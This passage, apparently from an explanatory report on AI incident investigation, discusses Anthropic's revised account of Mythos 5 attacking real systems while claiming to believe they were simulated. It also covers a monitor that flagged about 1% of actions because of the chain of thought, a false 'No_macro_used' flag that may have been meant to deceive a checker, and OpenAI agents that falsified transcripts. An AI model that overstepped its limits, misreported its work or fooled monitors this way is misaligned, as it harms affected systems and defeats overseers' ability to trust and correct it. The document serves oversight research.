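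The investigation also found that one of Anthropic's offline monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original run, because the model's talk of a simulation made them look permitted. The same monitor flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. Always removing the chain of thought wouldn't solve the problem, because in the research model's run the monitor probably depended on that model mentioning the harm it had done. A team that monitors its agents should run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought.

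### How the explanation changed

| July | September | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | Four | A set of transcripts that the first search had missed |
| Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise | Mythos 5 was biased towards that conclusion, and strong signs to the contrary hardly changed its actions | Fresh copies and edited replays |
| The most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real | The stop may have been luck | It stopped in 5.5% of replays |
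| Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Serious misalignment as well as a misconfiguration | All of the above |

The change came in steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, already named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic conceded that its July explanation had gone too far by accepting the model's account of its own beliefs.

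The July account's description of events held up much better than its explanation. It had quoted the passage in which Mythos 5 called a real upload "NOT okay", and had said that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour. Its statements about what the models believed, which rested on the chain of thought, did not hold up. Neither did its hint that newer models behave better, which rested on one run in which a model happened to stop. A day after publishing the long version, Anthropic corrected its figures for how long the package had been online and how many systems the research model had entered.

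An explanation can also keep circulating after it has been withdrawn. On 10 September, Stan (2026) covered the new assessment in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* but still told readers that the environment had lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it".

Anthropic had good reason to publish early because other companies needed to check their own tests. A developer can meet that need in an early account by reporting what the model did and which safeguards were missing. If the account has to mention motives, the developer can report what the model wrote and which experiments are still to come. The bank faces the same choice with its loan letter, because the reason in the chain of thought is the easiest to give but may be wrong.

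### A false flag in a script

Investigations before a release can start from something much smaller. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, turned up a script that used a macro but carried the flag "No_macro_used". The flag is false, but the script doesn't show why. The model may have written the flag first and then changed its method, or it may have added the flag for the person or program that would check the work.

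Developers use an NLA for this kind of question. If its explanation at the token where the model writes the flag mentions getting past a checker, that would suggest deception. This would be only a lead, because the verbalizer could infer the same thing from a script that contradicts its own label. A developer could then resample the script with and without any mention of a check in the prompt. If the false flag became much rarer without the mention, behavioural evidence would also support the suspicion.

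Mythos Preview had also shown a milder form of the summer's recklessness when it used low-level access to running programs to search for a user's credentials. Yet the later audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic says it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its limits. Auditors can investigate an odd line thoroughly and still miss a fault if their scenarios never trigger it.

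### Who may look

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an expanded arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. They work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools.

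The terms on publication matter as much as the access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it finds those redactions justified.

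METR's report on the incidents does not seem to be out yet, and the findings it has published since then concern other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. With much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can check only part of METR's conclusions.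 It also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the categories announced in October.

The OpenAI case shows what happens without such access. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. An investigator in that position can't show evidence to a fresh copy or replay a decision, the experiments that overturned Anthropic's July account. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders run the model. It is a weaker argument for also giving them activation tools, though they could use those tools to check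 a company's own readings.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is no real check because its staff is too small and has close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove them. The other main objection to this access is confidentiality, since some of what evaluators see could help attackers or competitors. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

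None of this justifies giving investigators less access. Gyges's points concern who appoints them and who can dismiss them, and confidentiality can justify redacting some material without shutting investigators out. However, an outsider who uses the company's NLA inherits any mistakes it makes, so investigators should repeat important findings with a method they control.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

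For years, the team's main aim was to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its top two priorities are monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

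One reason is that a model's text may reveal less as models do more of their reasoning silently. The other is that investigating incidents, Lindsey writes, often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of the context drove its decision. Anthropic also needs to explain its findings in a way the public can follow. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where the team could measure its progress.

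The September assessment supports this choice mostly by showing how much is missing. The internal tools gave a weak hint about what Mythos 5 was thinking, and the search for a cause in training found none.

### A record for the next investigation

Anthropic's July account mixed up what the model did, what it wrote and why it acted. Recording each in its own field makes it harder to do this by accident. The right-hand column uses the Mythos 5 case.

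| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One decision, at one point in the run | Why did the model go on to publish the package after noticing signs of a real network? |
| Evidence | Actions and tool results first, the model's own account separately | It sought accounts and published the package; it wrote that the internet was simulated |
| Rival causes | At least two, written down before testing | It couldn't recognise the evidence; it recognised it but read it with a bias; the evidence made little difference to its actions |
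| Test | An experiment whose result would differ between the rivals | Show the outputs to fresh copies; replay the decision with clearer evidence |
| Confidence | A separate level for each claim | Fairly high that its context biased its reading; low that it privately doubted the simulation; no root cause in training |
| Fix | The change, and the result that would show it worked | Isolate the test network; train on impossible tasks; check on scenarios kept out of training |

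Each entry needs a date, and new findings should go below old ones instead of replacing them. That way, if the bank's first entry is "the agent believed the amount was correct", the next investigator can see that this claim came from the chain of thought and was made before anyone had replayed step 12.
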